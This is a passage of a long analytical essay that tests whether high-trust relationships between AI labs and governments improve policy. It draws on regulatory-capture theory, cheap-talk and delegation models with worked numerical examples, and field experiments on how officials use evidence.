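# Do high-trust relationships between AI labs and governments reliably improve policy?

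## The claim and what it would take to test it

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments want to know what these models can do, and the labs want a say in the rules that governments write for them, so they often deal with each other through meetings, written submissions and joint tests of new models. Some people also move between jobs in labs and government. In *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, posted on the web forum LessWrong on 14 January 2023, Zac Hatfield-Dodds wrote that "high-trust relationships between labs and governments", and more generally well-informed policymakers, seem "robustly positive".

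Hatfield-Dodds worked at Anthropic, and the sentence comes from a short sketch of the company's work. He stressed that the essay gave only his own views. The claim appears after he says he expects AI to have fast-growing effects on employment, the economy and cybersecurity, and just before he tells readers where to find Anthropic's research. The rest of the essay covers technical grounds for hope about AI safety. He gives no argument for the claim, so anyone who wants to test it has to supply the reasoning first.

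### The case for the claim

The best argument for high-trust relationships starts from information asymmetry, because labs know more about their systems than officials do. Before a release, only the lab has the model, the results of its internal tests and the record of what went wrong in training. Officials who cannot ask the lab have to wait for the release or an accident to learn about problems. Outsiders cannot easily reproduce the lab's knowledge. Hatfield-Dodds reported that many techniques for making models behave as intended work only at large scale, which puts them beyond a university or ministry that can afford only small models. He also said that Anthropic studies how its own models fail, partly to inform policy.

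Speed makes the gap worse. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the scattered, shifting information that finely tuned rules require, and that in a field like AI they have to guess where the technology is going. He adds that US rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies increasingly use guidance documents and informal enforcement instead. If formal rules cannot keep up, a lab may still be able to inform policy in time by calling an official it trusts.

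Labs may disclose less to a government they see as hostile. Where no law compels disclosure, a lab's staff decide what to share, and they will probably share only the legal minimum if they expect a leak, a lawsuit or an angry hearing. This is a guess about incentives, but it's also possible that a company that fears a heavy penalty for silence would disclose more than one that counts on goodwill.

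Trust might also help labs act together. Hatfield-Dodds thought that if one major lab saw something truly frightening, the others would agree to halt work on more capable models until someone had investigated it. He listed antitrust law among the obstacles, since competitors who agree to stop work may be breaking it. A government that believed the labs' account of the danger could remove that obstacle quickly.

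Dickinson starts from much the same facts about officials and reaches a very different conclusion. He expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and he would rather leave most new problems to courts that apply old, general law on fraud, contract and injury. His article argues for less regulation in general, and a reader may discount it for that. Even so, the less officials know from other sources, the more they gain from what a lab tells them, and the less able they are to notice when the lab has slanted its account.

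### From trust to results

The case above describes a route from trust to public benefit, and the route has four links:

1. Trust leads labs to disclose more and to give officials access to models and staff.
2. Disclosure and access leave officials better informed.
3. Better-informed officials make better policy.
4. Better policy produces better results for the public.

Each of these steps can fail even when the others succeed. Suppose a lab finds that a new model can plan attacks on computer networks. The lab may give a friendly ministry only the reassuring results, or it may share everything with a ministry that has nobody who can interpret it. An official who understands the danger may lack the legal power to act, or a minister may overrule her. And a sensible rule may achieve little if a lab in another country releases a similar model a month later.

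Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links holds 80% of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain would then hold only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). Real links are not independent, because a competent government is likely to do well at several of them. Even so, proving that trusted labs disclose more would fall far short of proving that policy improves.

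The chain leaves out two complications. First, officials can learn about AI without trusting labs, by hiring their own engineers, paying for outside research, protecting whistleblowers or compelling disclosure by law. Hatfield-Dodds's sentence joins trusting relationships to well-informed policymakers, but a government could have either without the other. The right comparison is therefore with the policy officials would have made without the relationship, when they might still have been well informed. Second, trust can change policy without informing anyone, as when an official simply defers to a lab on a rule.

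The word "robustly" makes the claim stronger still. An arrangement is robustly good if it does good in most plausible circumstances, not just on average across them. If close ties bring a gain of 10 in three of ten equally likely situations and a loss of 2 in the other seven, the average is a gain of 1.6, but the ties do harm more often than not. For labs and governments, the circumstances that matter include whether the lab is honest, how far its interests differ from the public's, how expert the officials are and who won the last election.

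The strong reading is the one with practical consequences, though it is a little unfair to hold a passing phrase, softened by "seems", to so exact a meaning. Someone who thinks close ties are robustly good can recommend them without asking what kind of lab and government are involved, but that question still matters to someone who thinks they are good only on average.

### Trust and trustworthiness

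Trust here means willingness to act on another party's word, or to grant it access, without checking everything. A party is trustworthy if it is honest, competent and reliable on the matter at hand, which is what makes trust in it warranted. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk about public life in general, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that more trust is not a sensible aim. She gives the example of people who trusted too much and gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She wants people to judge trustworthiness first, then place or refuse trust intelligently. A Gresham College lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, similarly argues that although misplaced trust can benefit a swindler, trust benefits those who place it only if they place it well.

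The phrase "on the matter at hand" is important for AI because an official can reasonably trust a lab on one subject and not on another. A lab may report its test results accurately and still give poor advice on how much it should pay when its products cause harm.

Trust also runs in two directions. A lab trusts a government when it is confident that officials will keep trade secrets, will not punish candour and will not pass what they learn to a competitor. This trust should encourage disclosure, and it is the source of most of the benefit in the case for the claim. A government trusts a lab when it is ready to take the lab's statements as true and its advice as sound. This saves time and money on checking, but it also creates most of the danger, because it exposes officials to a lab that misleads them. In principle, a government could earn labs' trust by being discreet and fair while still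 verifying what they say. Only evidence can settle whether labs would stay as open with a government that checked their every statement.

### Regulatory capture and how to prove it

The best-known danger of close ties is regulatory capture, where an industry steers rules or enforcement away from the public interest and towards its own. Much of the modern literature goes back to *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He analysed regulation as something that firms buy. Firms want to use the state's power to coerce to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices, and they can offer campaign money and political support in return. The public loses more than the industry gains, but no single voter has much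 reason to study any one measure.

Stigler's evidence came from the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks took business from railways mostly on short hauls, so he expected tighter limits in states where the average rail haul was short, and he found them. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in their essay on Stigler's article, point out that a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits, because rail hauls may be long where few people live, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there.

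Stigler's firms pay for what they get, so they do not need anyone's trust. Cultural capture, a term James Kwak uses in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Carpenter and Moss, is the form of capture most relevant to Hatfield-Dodds's claim. Regulators who deal with an industry every day may come to share its views, possibly without noticing. Stigler's captured officials created rules that shut out competitors, but Carpenter and Moss add that officials may instead weaken rules or leave them unenforced, which the editors call corrosive capture. Preemption, in which a federal measure stops US states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject, can be used for this. In the editors' example, two federal banking regulators issued a series of rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s that exempted national banks and federal thrifts from state mortgage laws.

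Carpenter and Moss think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. For a full proof, they think the person alleging capture should first define the public interest specifically enough that the definition could be proved wrong. That person should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended that shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

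A rule that matches a company's wishes doesn't show that the company influenced it. Carpenter notes in his chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that the interests of the industry and the public may simply coincide. If a lab asks for mandatory safety testing and a legislature requires it, the lab may have persuaded the legislators, they may already have favoured testing because it was a good idea, or the lab may have endorsed a bill that it saw was going to pass. Nor does a law that passes despite a lab's opposition show that the lab had no influence, since the law might have been stricter without its lobbying.

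A company's hope of influence also doesn't prove that it has any. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it grew older. The letter records only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected, though generations of writers have quoted it as evidence of regulatory capture.

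The standard is strict, and Carpenter and Moss say that its requirement of intent may lead them to miss real cases. The American example they consider closest to a full proof is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not let in a new trunk airline since 1938, but even there they find it hard to prove that the industry was the cause. The public interest is also hard to state. Carpenter suggests in a ProMarket article that one might infer it from the statutes Congress has passed, but this helps little on a subject where Congress has passed few. There is no accepted measure of how much bias makes an agency captured, according to *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* in The Regulatory Review.

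Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would do better to abolish or replace the regulation. A close relationship could therefore bias policy somewhat and still be worth having for the information it brings. In Tai's formal model in *Regulatory Capture and Quality* (2016), the chance to sway an official can lead an industry to produce more information.

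### Three ways the claim could be false

Besides capture, the claim could fail through misdirection or breakdown. In misdirection, the lab is candid and the officials are honest and competent, but they work well together towards an end other than good public policy, such as an advantage for one ministry or for the party in power. In breakdown, a dispute, a leak or a change of government ends the trust, and the disclosures that depended on it stop, possibly when officials need them most. Breakdown can also be partial. A commenter under Hatfield-Dodds's post objected that a lab may be on excellent terms with one part of a government and at odds with another.

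Researchers have studied these questions using formal models, experiments and statistical studies. A formal model can show what follows from stated assumptions about what an adviser wants and knows, but not how often those assumptions are true. Experiments can isolate cause and effect by randomly assigning some officials or firms to closer contact than others, though usually in a narrower setting than national AI policy. Statistical studies of banks, drug companies and other regulated firms can show how large and how common an effect is, if researchers can rule out other explanations of the kind that undermined Stigler's findings on trucks. Their results may not carry over to AI.

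Historians and accident investigators can trace step by step how a relationship shaped a decision. However, they tend to study disasters, and a friendly call that prevented one seldom leaves a record. Interviews and lobbying records are good evidence of what companies wanted and did, but poor evidence of whether it worked. Comparing company requests with the final text of a law can show that the two agree, but researchers need drafts, dates and testimony from the people who wrote the law to begin to explain why. Records of voluntary testing and incident reporting are most useful for judging whether labs disclose information and whether officials learn, and much less useful for judging whether policy improved as a result.

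## What formal models say about trusting an interested expert

Economists have long studied what happens when a decision-maker takes advice from someone who knows more but wants something different. Much of this work builds on *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In their model, an expert learns a fact and sends a message about it to a listener, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this a model of "cheap talk" because sending a message has no direct effect on either party and nobody can check whether it is true.

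### A lab that knows and a policymaker who decides

Suppose a policymaker has to decide how freely a lab may release a new AI model. Her action a runs from 0 (no release) to 1 (release without conditions). The best action for the public, s, depends on how safe the model is. The lab knows s, but the policymaker knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The harm to the public from her choice is (a − s)², so doubling her error quadruples the harm.

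The lab wants the policy a = s + b, where s is the policy that is best for the public and b is the lab's bias. If b is 0.2 and the best policy for an AI model is 0.5, the lab wants 0.7. Both sides know b.

If the policymaker believed exact figures, the lab would report 0.7 for the model that deserves 0.5 and get its way. But she knows the bias, so she would subtract 0.2 from every report. The lab would expect this and report 0.9, she would subtract 0.4, and soon the figures would mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that only vague messages can be credible. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the lab in effect divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one contains s. In a corrigendum, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

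Vague messages work because they rule out small exaggerations. At b = 0.05, the lab can send at most three different messages, which mean roughly "below 0.13", "between 0.13 and 0.47" and "above 0.47". The policymaker responds to each with the midpoint of its interval, about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A lab whose model deserves 0.40 would like 0.45. The honest message gets it 0.30. The next one up would get it 0.73, which is further from 0.45, so the lab stays honest.

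The larger the lab's bias b, the fewer distinct messages it can sustain. It can sustain N messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. At b = 0.20 it can sustain only two, "below 0.1" and "above 0.1". With two messages, the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2b, which falls to zero when b reaches 1/4. From that point on, the policymaker learns nothing from the lab, even though the lab knows the exact value of s and, before either side knew it, both would have preferred honest reporting.

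### What trust gains and what it costs

A policymaker who has no contact with the lab does best to choose 0.5, and her expected loss is 1/12. One who listens sceptically, in the way just described, has an expected loss of 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, where N is the largest number of messages that the lab can sustain. One who trusts the lab and adopts its recommendation always chooses a value b too high, so she loses b².

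| Bias b | No contact | Sceptical listening | Adopting the lab's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.123 |

At a bias of 0.05, trust does about six times better than scepticism, because the vague messages leave out most of what the lab knows. Trust stops helping when b² reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.289. At a bias of 0.35, the policymaker would have done better with no advice from the lab.

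That threshold is also the standard deviation of s, which measures how uncertain the policymaker is before she hears from anyone. When losses grow with the square of the error, her expected loss is the variance of s if she ignores the lab and b² if she trusts it, whatever the distribution of s. So trusting the lab beats ignoring it only when the lab's bias is smaller than her initial uncertainty.

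A government with other sources of knowledge should therefore be choosier about whom it trusts. If its own engineers can narrow s to a range half as wide, the average loss from an unaided guess is only 0.021. Officials would then do worse by simply adopting the advice of a lab with a bias of 0.20, which was worth trusting when they knew nothing. Trust is valuable because labs know more than governments, and the size of that gap depends partly on how much governments have spent on their own expertise.

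In practice officials don't know a lab's bias, b. Suppose there is an even chance that it is 0.05 or 0.45. The average is 0.25, which is below the threshold, but the expected loss from trusting the lab is (0.0025 + 0.2025)/2 = 0.1025, more than the 0.083 from ignoring it. In general, the expected loss from trust is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias, so uncertainty about a lab's motives is a reason against trusting it even when the best guess about them is favourable. A policymaker who could find out which lab she faced would trust the one with the small bias and ignore the other. Her expected loss would fall to about 0.043, so following O'Neill's advice to judge trustworthiness before placing trust would help considerably here.

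### Trust as delegation

The figures for trust assume that the policymaker believes the lab and does not correct its recommendation for bias. She could subtract b from the recommendation and learn s exactly, but if the lab expects her to do that, it will exaggerate, and they will be back to vague messages. Trust helps only if she can bind herself not to correct the advice, which amounts to delegating the decision to the lab. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make the same distinction between the two models, in that a listener in cheap talk cannot commit to a rule for turning messages into decisions, and delegation removes that difficulty.

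Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared delegation with sceptical listening. He found that a decision-maker prefers to delegate to a better-informed agent as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the example above, delegation is better at every level of bias for which the lab's messages carry any information.

A close relationship might supply the necessary commitment, since an official who kept overruling a friendly lab would soon lose its goodwill. But officials may also adopt advice because they do not realize it is slanted. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani 2000), a draft on financial advisers, models an investor whose strategic sophistication is uncertain. In the release example, a naive official and one who delegates deliberately lose the same amount at any given bias, but only the naive official will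 still defer when the bias, b, is 0.35.

Dessein found that keeping a veto when delegating to an expert typically leaves the decision-maker worse off than delegating without one, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The likely reason is that the expert shapes proposals around what the decision-maker will accept, so the proposals reveal less of what the expert knows.

The policymaker does better if she sets limits in advance. Suppose she lets the lab choose but forbids any action above 1 − b, so that every model faces some minimum conditions however safe the lab believes it to be. Her expected loss is then b² − 4b³/3. At a bias of 0.20, the limit lowers her expected loss from 0.040 to 0.029. At 0.35, it lowers the loss from 0.123 to 0.065, which is enough to make a harmful relationship worth having. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) studied a decision-maker who keeps the decision but can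 commit to ruling out some options before she hears the advice. They found that this commitment improves the advice and can leave her better off than full delegation.

Delegating a decision to an expert looks less attractive when the expert also chooses what to investigate. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert who will make the decision learns only what he needs to find his own favourite option. If he instead has to persuade a decision-maker, he knows she will discount advice based on such self-serving research. In some settings he therefore gathers information that is equally useful to both of them, and communication then works better than delegation. This matters for AI because labs choose which tests to run. A lab that expects the government to defer to it may mainly study whether a product is ready to sell, but sceptical questions about misuse would give it a reason to study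 misuse.

Scepticism may protect officials less when the subject is complicated. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) changes the standard model so that there are many possible actions and the decision-maker knows little about what each would do. In one equilibrium, the expert gets exactly what it would have chosen with full authority. Crawford and Sobel's simpler setting favours the decision-maker. If AI policy is closer to the complex case, a ministry could formally keep the final say and still end up with the lab's preferred policy.

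### A second adviser

Governments can also consult a second expert. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends the model to two experts who both know s and speak in turn, each hearing what the other says. The result depends on whether the experts are biased in the same direction.

Krishna and Morgan conclude that "bad advice drives out good advice" in an example with two experts who both want too high an action. One has a bias of 1/40 and the other a bias of 1/9. Consulting only the less biased expert leaves the decision-maker with an expected loss of 0.0083, and consulting only the more biased one leaves her with 0.0332. If both experts influence her, her expected loss is at least 0.0247, about three times the loss from consulting the less biased expert alone. The less biased expert can now exaggerate and count on the other to go along, so she has to treat both with more caution.

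By this reasoning, if five labs all want lighter liability, a ministry that consults all five about it learns no more than it would from the least biased one. That conclusion is too strong for real labs, which have tested different models and know different things. Krishna and Morgan gave their experts identical knowledge to isolate the effect of strategy, and they note that pooling different knowledge is a separate reason to consult more than one expert.

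Experts who lean in opposite directions help a great deal. Suppose a critic who wants stricter policy than s speaks first, and the lab can object only by proposing a figure at least 2b higher than the critic's. If the critic has told the truth, an objection would move policy from b below the lab's ideal to at least b above it, so the lab gains nothing and agrees. If the critic has understated s, the lab gains by objecting, and policy ends up above s, which the critic likes even less than the truth. The critic therefore reports s honestly. The method fails only when s is above 1 − 2b, because there is no room for a figure 2b higher. The policymaker then learns only that s is high.

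The policymaker's expected loss in this arrangement is 2b³/3. If the lab's bias is 0.20, the loss is about 0.005, compared with 0.040 if she trusts the lab alone. If the bias is 0.35, the loss is 0.029, compared with 0.083 if she ignores the lab and 0.123 if she trusts it. The critic can be more biased than the lab, but if both are extremists, with a bias of at least 1/2 in opposite directions, she learns nothing from either. The order in which they speak also matters when only one is an extremist, and in Krishna and Morgan's example the advice becomes worthless if the extremist speaks last.

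The arrangement needs a critic who knows what the lab knows. A consumer group or university researcher who has never seen an unreleased model cannot tell the policymaker what s is, or credibly threaten to. Other labs know more, but on many questions they share the first lab's bias. Access to the model and its test results is therefore much more useful to a critic than a seat at the meeting.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives another reason to use opposed advisers, which is that they search harder for evidence. Suppose one investigator must look for evidence both for and against a release, and her reward depends on the decision. Once she has found evidence for it, evidence against it would return the decision to where it started, so she has little reason to keep looking. Two advocates, each rewarded when the decision goes their way, will both keep searching. Each will also hide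 unhelpful evidence, so the method works best when the other side can find that evidence independently.

### Claims that officials can check

In all these models the lab can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts them with a line of work that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. The paper examines the intermediate case, where people can lie but lying carries a penalty.

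If a lab can withhold its test results but cannot falsify them, officials can learn something from its silence. Suppose labs test their models for danger on a scale from 0 to 10, and officials know that every lab has run the test. If officials assume that silent labs score 5 on average, every lab with a score below 5 will publish it to show that it is safer. The labs that remain silent are then more dangerous on average, so officials assume worse of them, and labs with scores of 6 or 7 also have a reason to publish. This continues until only labs with the worst score have nothing to gain from publishing.

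This works without trust, and trust can even prevent it. An official who gives a friendly lab the benefit of the doubt will keep assuming a score of 5, so a lab with an 8 can keep quiet. Where officials can check claims and know which tests exist, suspicion of silence may lead labs to disclose more than the trust that the case for close relationships relies on. But if officials cannot tell whether a lab ran a test, its silence may simply mean that it has nothing to report.

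Some information about AI is much easier to check than the rest. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that providers' private information gives them considerable room to evade rules when the regulator has to prove a violation. Regulators could demand full access, or they could make the provider prove compliance and rely only on black-box access, which means sending inputs to a model and observing its outputs. The paper treats the second approach as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that work even when people exploit what only they know. It derives a condition that regulators can use to tell whether they can enforce a given requirement at all. If a requirement meets that condition, officials would need much less trust in the lab's account of itself.

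### Help instead of advice

A lab can influence policy without changing anyone's mind. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) note that lobbyists' behaviour often looks odd if their aim is to buy votes or persuade. They model lobbying as a matching grant of policy information, political intelligence and labour, which lobbyists give to legislators who already share their aims.

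Suppose a legislator wants a law on AI testing, and her staff can spend ten hours a week on it. A lab that likes her bill offers an hour of its experts' time for every hour her staff put in. The bill now gets twenty hours of work a week, and she may move staff from housing to AI because each hour now achieves more there. Her opinions haven't changed, and everything the lab has told her may be true.

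The cheap-talk models cannot represent this kind of influence, because the lab's bias lies in its choice of whom to help. A legislator who wants strict liability for AI harms gets no offer of help, and her bill moves more slowly. Legislators as a group could become better informed while policy shifts towards what the lab wants. The pattern would also be hard to detect by Carpenter and Moss's standards for capture, since a researcher looking for legislators who changed their votes would find none.

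Hall and Miler apply the idea to oversight of government agencies. Legislators have little incentive or capacity to challenge an agency's decisions, but lobbyists can do part of the work for them. By intervening, a legislator gets the agency's attention and warns it that ignoring the legislator may bring an investigation that hurts its reputation. A lab with allies in the legislature could press an agency this way even if it has never met the agency's staff.

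### When an agency and a firm work together against the legislature

The models so far treat the government as a single actor with one set of aims. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, divide it into a legislature that sets the terms of regulation and an agency that supervises the firm. The firm knows its true costs, the agency sometimes discovers them, and the legislature relies on the agency's reports. The agency can hide what it finds but cannot invent evidence.

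A firm with low costs profits when the legislature thinks its costs may be high, because it then gets more generous terms. If the legislature's ignorance is worth $10 million a year to the firm, the firm would pay up to that amount to have the agency report that it found nothing. Favours such as a future job are an inefficient way to pay an official, so suppose that $10 million spent by the firm is worth only $5 million to her. The legislature can then counter the firm's offer by paying the agency at least $5 million for evidence it brings forward, or by changing the regulation so that the firm gains less from secrecy.

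Laffont and Tirole conclude that the proper response to the threat of capture is to reduce interest groups' stakes in regulation. For a regulated firm, this means weaker rewards for cutting costs, so the legislature accepts some inefficiency to guard against capture even if no one ever strikes a corrupt bargain. They also find that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, meaning regulation that leaves the legislature less informed than the firm. An agency can serve such a group just by withholding information from the legislature. They contrast this with the supply-and-demand view of capture, which is closely associated with Stigler.

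The same structure could arise when a government testing body finds a serious danger in a lab's model and has to decide what to tell ministers. If the body depends on the lab's goodwill for access to the next model, the lab can reward silence by continuing the relationship, without paying any money. No court would enforce such a bargain, so it would depend on the two sides trusting each other, and that trust would harm the public.

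### Cooperation with penalties behind it

The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite built their theory of regulation around this difficulty. In *Tripartism* (1991), they argue that the conditions that help regulators and firms cooperate often also encourage capture and corruption. Governments commonly guard against capture by limiting officials' discretion, rotating staff and giving an agency several industries to oversee. But these measures also hinder cooperation, because officials need discretion and time with a firm to learn whether they can trust it.

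Cooperation is still worthwhile because both sides save money on inspections and lawyers when an agency is flexible with a firm that complies in good faith. But a lenient agency may tempt the firm to cheat. Suppose a year of mutual good faith is worth 3 to the firm, a year of cheating a lenient agency is worth 5, and a year of strict enforcement is worth 1. If the firm cheats and the agency becomes strict in response, the firm gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 every year after, compared with complying. A firm that expects to deal with the agency for a long time will comply, as long as the agency would notice the cheating.

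*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes a pyramid of enforcement. Regulators start with persuasion. If the firm does not respond, they move to warnings, then civil and criminal penalties, and finally revoke its licence. They return to milder measures when the firm starts to cooperate. The threat of severe penalties lets regulators start gently, because the firm knows what will follow if it exploits their leniency. An agency that can only ask for voluntary cooperation has no such threat to back up its persuasion.

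Penalties do not stop an agency from colluding with the firm, since an agency that the firm has won over will not use them. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want to give public-interest groups a formal role, which they call tripartism. Such a group would see the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and be able to bring a case if the regulator will not. The agency and the firm could then stay on close terms at less risk to the public. Ayres and Braithwaite even conclude that some forms of capture are desirable.

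*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds a similar watchdog to a model of AI regulation. The model includes users, developers, regulators and a "commentariat", which can either investigate and reveal what a developer or regulator has done or make a recommendation without investigating. Investigating takes effort, and a commentariat that skips it gives users false assurance.

Critics doubt that public-interest groups can play this role. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite take too little account of the subtle and varied influence of interest groups, so their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the public better. The objection has some force for AI, where few outside groups have the technical staff to use full access and some may depend on money from people with a stake in the industry. Even so, the proposal does not need a disinterested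 group, because in Krishna and Morgan's model a well-informed adviser with an opposing bias was enough.

Reiss (2012), writing in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, takes a more relaxed view of close relationships between regulators and industry. She points out that industry can help regulators avoid harmful side effects of their rules. She suggests that scholars stop name-calling and identify when a close relationship serves the public interest and when it undermines it, which she regards as an empirical question. The models support her view, since the same relationship can help or harm depending on quantities that theory alone can't determine.

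### Which assumptions fit AI labs

The assumption that the lab knows more than officials fits the behaviour of an unreleased model well, but it fits s, the best policy, badly. The best policy also depends on economics, law and what the public values, and even an honest lab can be wrong about these. If a lab has a bias of 0.20 and its estimate of s has an error, unrelated to s, with a standard deviation of 0.20, the error adds as much to the expected loss from trusting the lab as the bias does. The loss rises from 0.040 to 0.080, which is almost as bad as ignoring the lab.

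In these models, the lab has a single, known bias. Real labs probably have a small bias on some subjects, such as keeping AI models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and a large one on others, such as taxes, copyright or liability. Officials would have to estimate this bias separately for each subject.

Squared losses treat too much freedom and too little as equally bad, but some dangers of AI would be hard to reverse. If errors towards too much freedom are four times as bad as equal errors towards too little, a policymaker who ignores the lab should choose 1/3 rather than 1/2, and her expected loss is 0.148. Trusting the lab gives a loss of 4b², so it is better only if the lab's bias is below about 0.19, instead of 0.289. If excessive caution were the worse mistake, for instance because it delayed useful medicines, a lab that leans towards freedom would be worth trusting at a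 higher bias.

Policies also differ in more than how strict they are. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. The paper finds that weak safety rules imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe than no rules would. So if a lab advised officials to regulate only the businesses using its models, the harm might not be small, even if the advice seemed like a modest compromise.

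The basic advice model covers a single decision, but labs and governments deal with each other repeatedly. Repetition can keep a lab honest if it wants officials to believe it in the future. It also lets a lab build credibility by telling the truth on small matters, then mislead officials on the decision where doing so benefits the lab most. A lab that thinks the next two years will decide who leads the industry may care little about its standing with officials after that, in which case the threat of stricter treatment later does much less to deter it from misleading them.

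Finally, Crawford and Sobel's listener wants only to choose well, but officials have interests of their own. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses a game between users, developers and regulators in which the money for regulation may come from taxes on AI product sales, or from governments that spend more on it as more people use AI. Such a regulator has a reason to want the industry to grow, and could favour growth over the public interest even if the lab told it the whole truth.

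## Experiments with officials, auditors and regulated firms

A direct experimental test of Hatfield-Dodds's claim would randomly assign many pairs of AI labs and governments to close or distant relationships and compare the policies that followed. There are too few labs and governments for that, and few ministers would let chance decide whom they trust. Researchers have instead tested individual steps by which trust might lead to public benefit, mostly in fields far from AI. The experiments below are most useful for answering the narrower questions of whether officials act on information they lacked before and who gets the chance to give it to them.

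### Information that changed a policy

The best evidence that information can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments that together covered 2,150 municipalities. The researchers worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan body that trains mayors and represents their interests at the federal level.

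The larger experiment took place at the confederation's 2016 convention, which 1,818 mayors in the sample attended. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on the simple policy of sending taxpayers letters reminding them to pay. A local instructor explained the letters, handed out a short written brief and went through the results of earlier trials, including one in Peru that found plain reminder letters raised tax compliance by 10%.

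Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. Attending the session had raised the chance that a municipality used reminder letters by 10.3 percentage points. The rate in the control group was 31.7%. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to about 21 points. Tax officials' answers gave almost the same estimate as mayors' answers, which makes it less likely that the mayors were just saying what the interviewers wanted to hear.

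That estimate applies to mayors who came because they were invited, and only 37.9% of invited mayors came. For every 100 mayors invited, about 4 municipalities adopted the policy that would not have done so otherwise. The policy was cheap, easy to carry out and uncontroversial, and it was expected to raise money that mayors wanted. Advice calling for expensive or unpopular rules on AI would presumably persuade fewer officials.

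The session seems to have worked at least partly by changing beliefs. In the control group, officials' guesses about the effect of the letters were on average 7 points away from the 12% figure presented at the session. Attending cut this error by 1.4 points, or about a fifth. The mayors' tax staff, who had not attended, also guessed better, so the mayors must have passed on some of what they learned.

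Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation with no evidence behind it would have worked just as well. This matters a lot for the claim about labs, because poor evidence will sometimes lead officials to reject bad advice, but only if they are responding to the evidence rather than to their trust in the adviser. The researchers call the confederation a trusted organisation and warn that mayors might have reacted differently to the same findings from a think tank or the press. The confederation also had no obvious stake in whether a town sent out letters. In the terms of the formal models, its bias was close to zero, which makes this a favourable case for trust and weak evidence about a lab that advises on its own liability.

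The experiment also did not measure results for the public. The researchers could not observe tax compliance in the administrative data, so the claim that the new letters brought in more tax depends on the earlier trials.

### How officials weigh evidence

Officials who welcome information may still misread it. In their second experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They then offered each official the result of one real study, chosen at random, and disclosed only its location and number of participants. The officials could buy the result with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average, they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36 under the researchers' assumptions.

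After seeing a study's result, officials moved their own estimates about a third of the way towards it on average, though around a quarter of them did not move at all. They gave more weight to larger studies, but much less than the difference in size justified. The Colombian study was about 11 times as large as the Jamaican one, so the researchers calculated that someone following the rules of probability would have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their prior belief. The officials gave it 1.8 times as much.

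*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) looked more closely at such errors. Its 400 participants came from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only about a fifth were government officials, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a hypothetical programme to raise school enrolment. They then saw two invented study results, which were randomly better or worse than they had expected and came with wide, narrow or no confidence intervals, and gave their probabilities again.

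Participants updated more on good news than on bad news, but the size of the difference depends on the analysis. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the new result and 1 means adopting it completely, they gave good news an average of 0.17 more weight in one analysis. In another, which kept only answers between 0 and 1, the difference was 0.08 and not statistically significant. The evidence that participants paid too little attention to the width of the intervals is less consistent, with only one of three regressions finding a significant effect.

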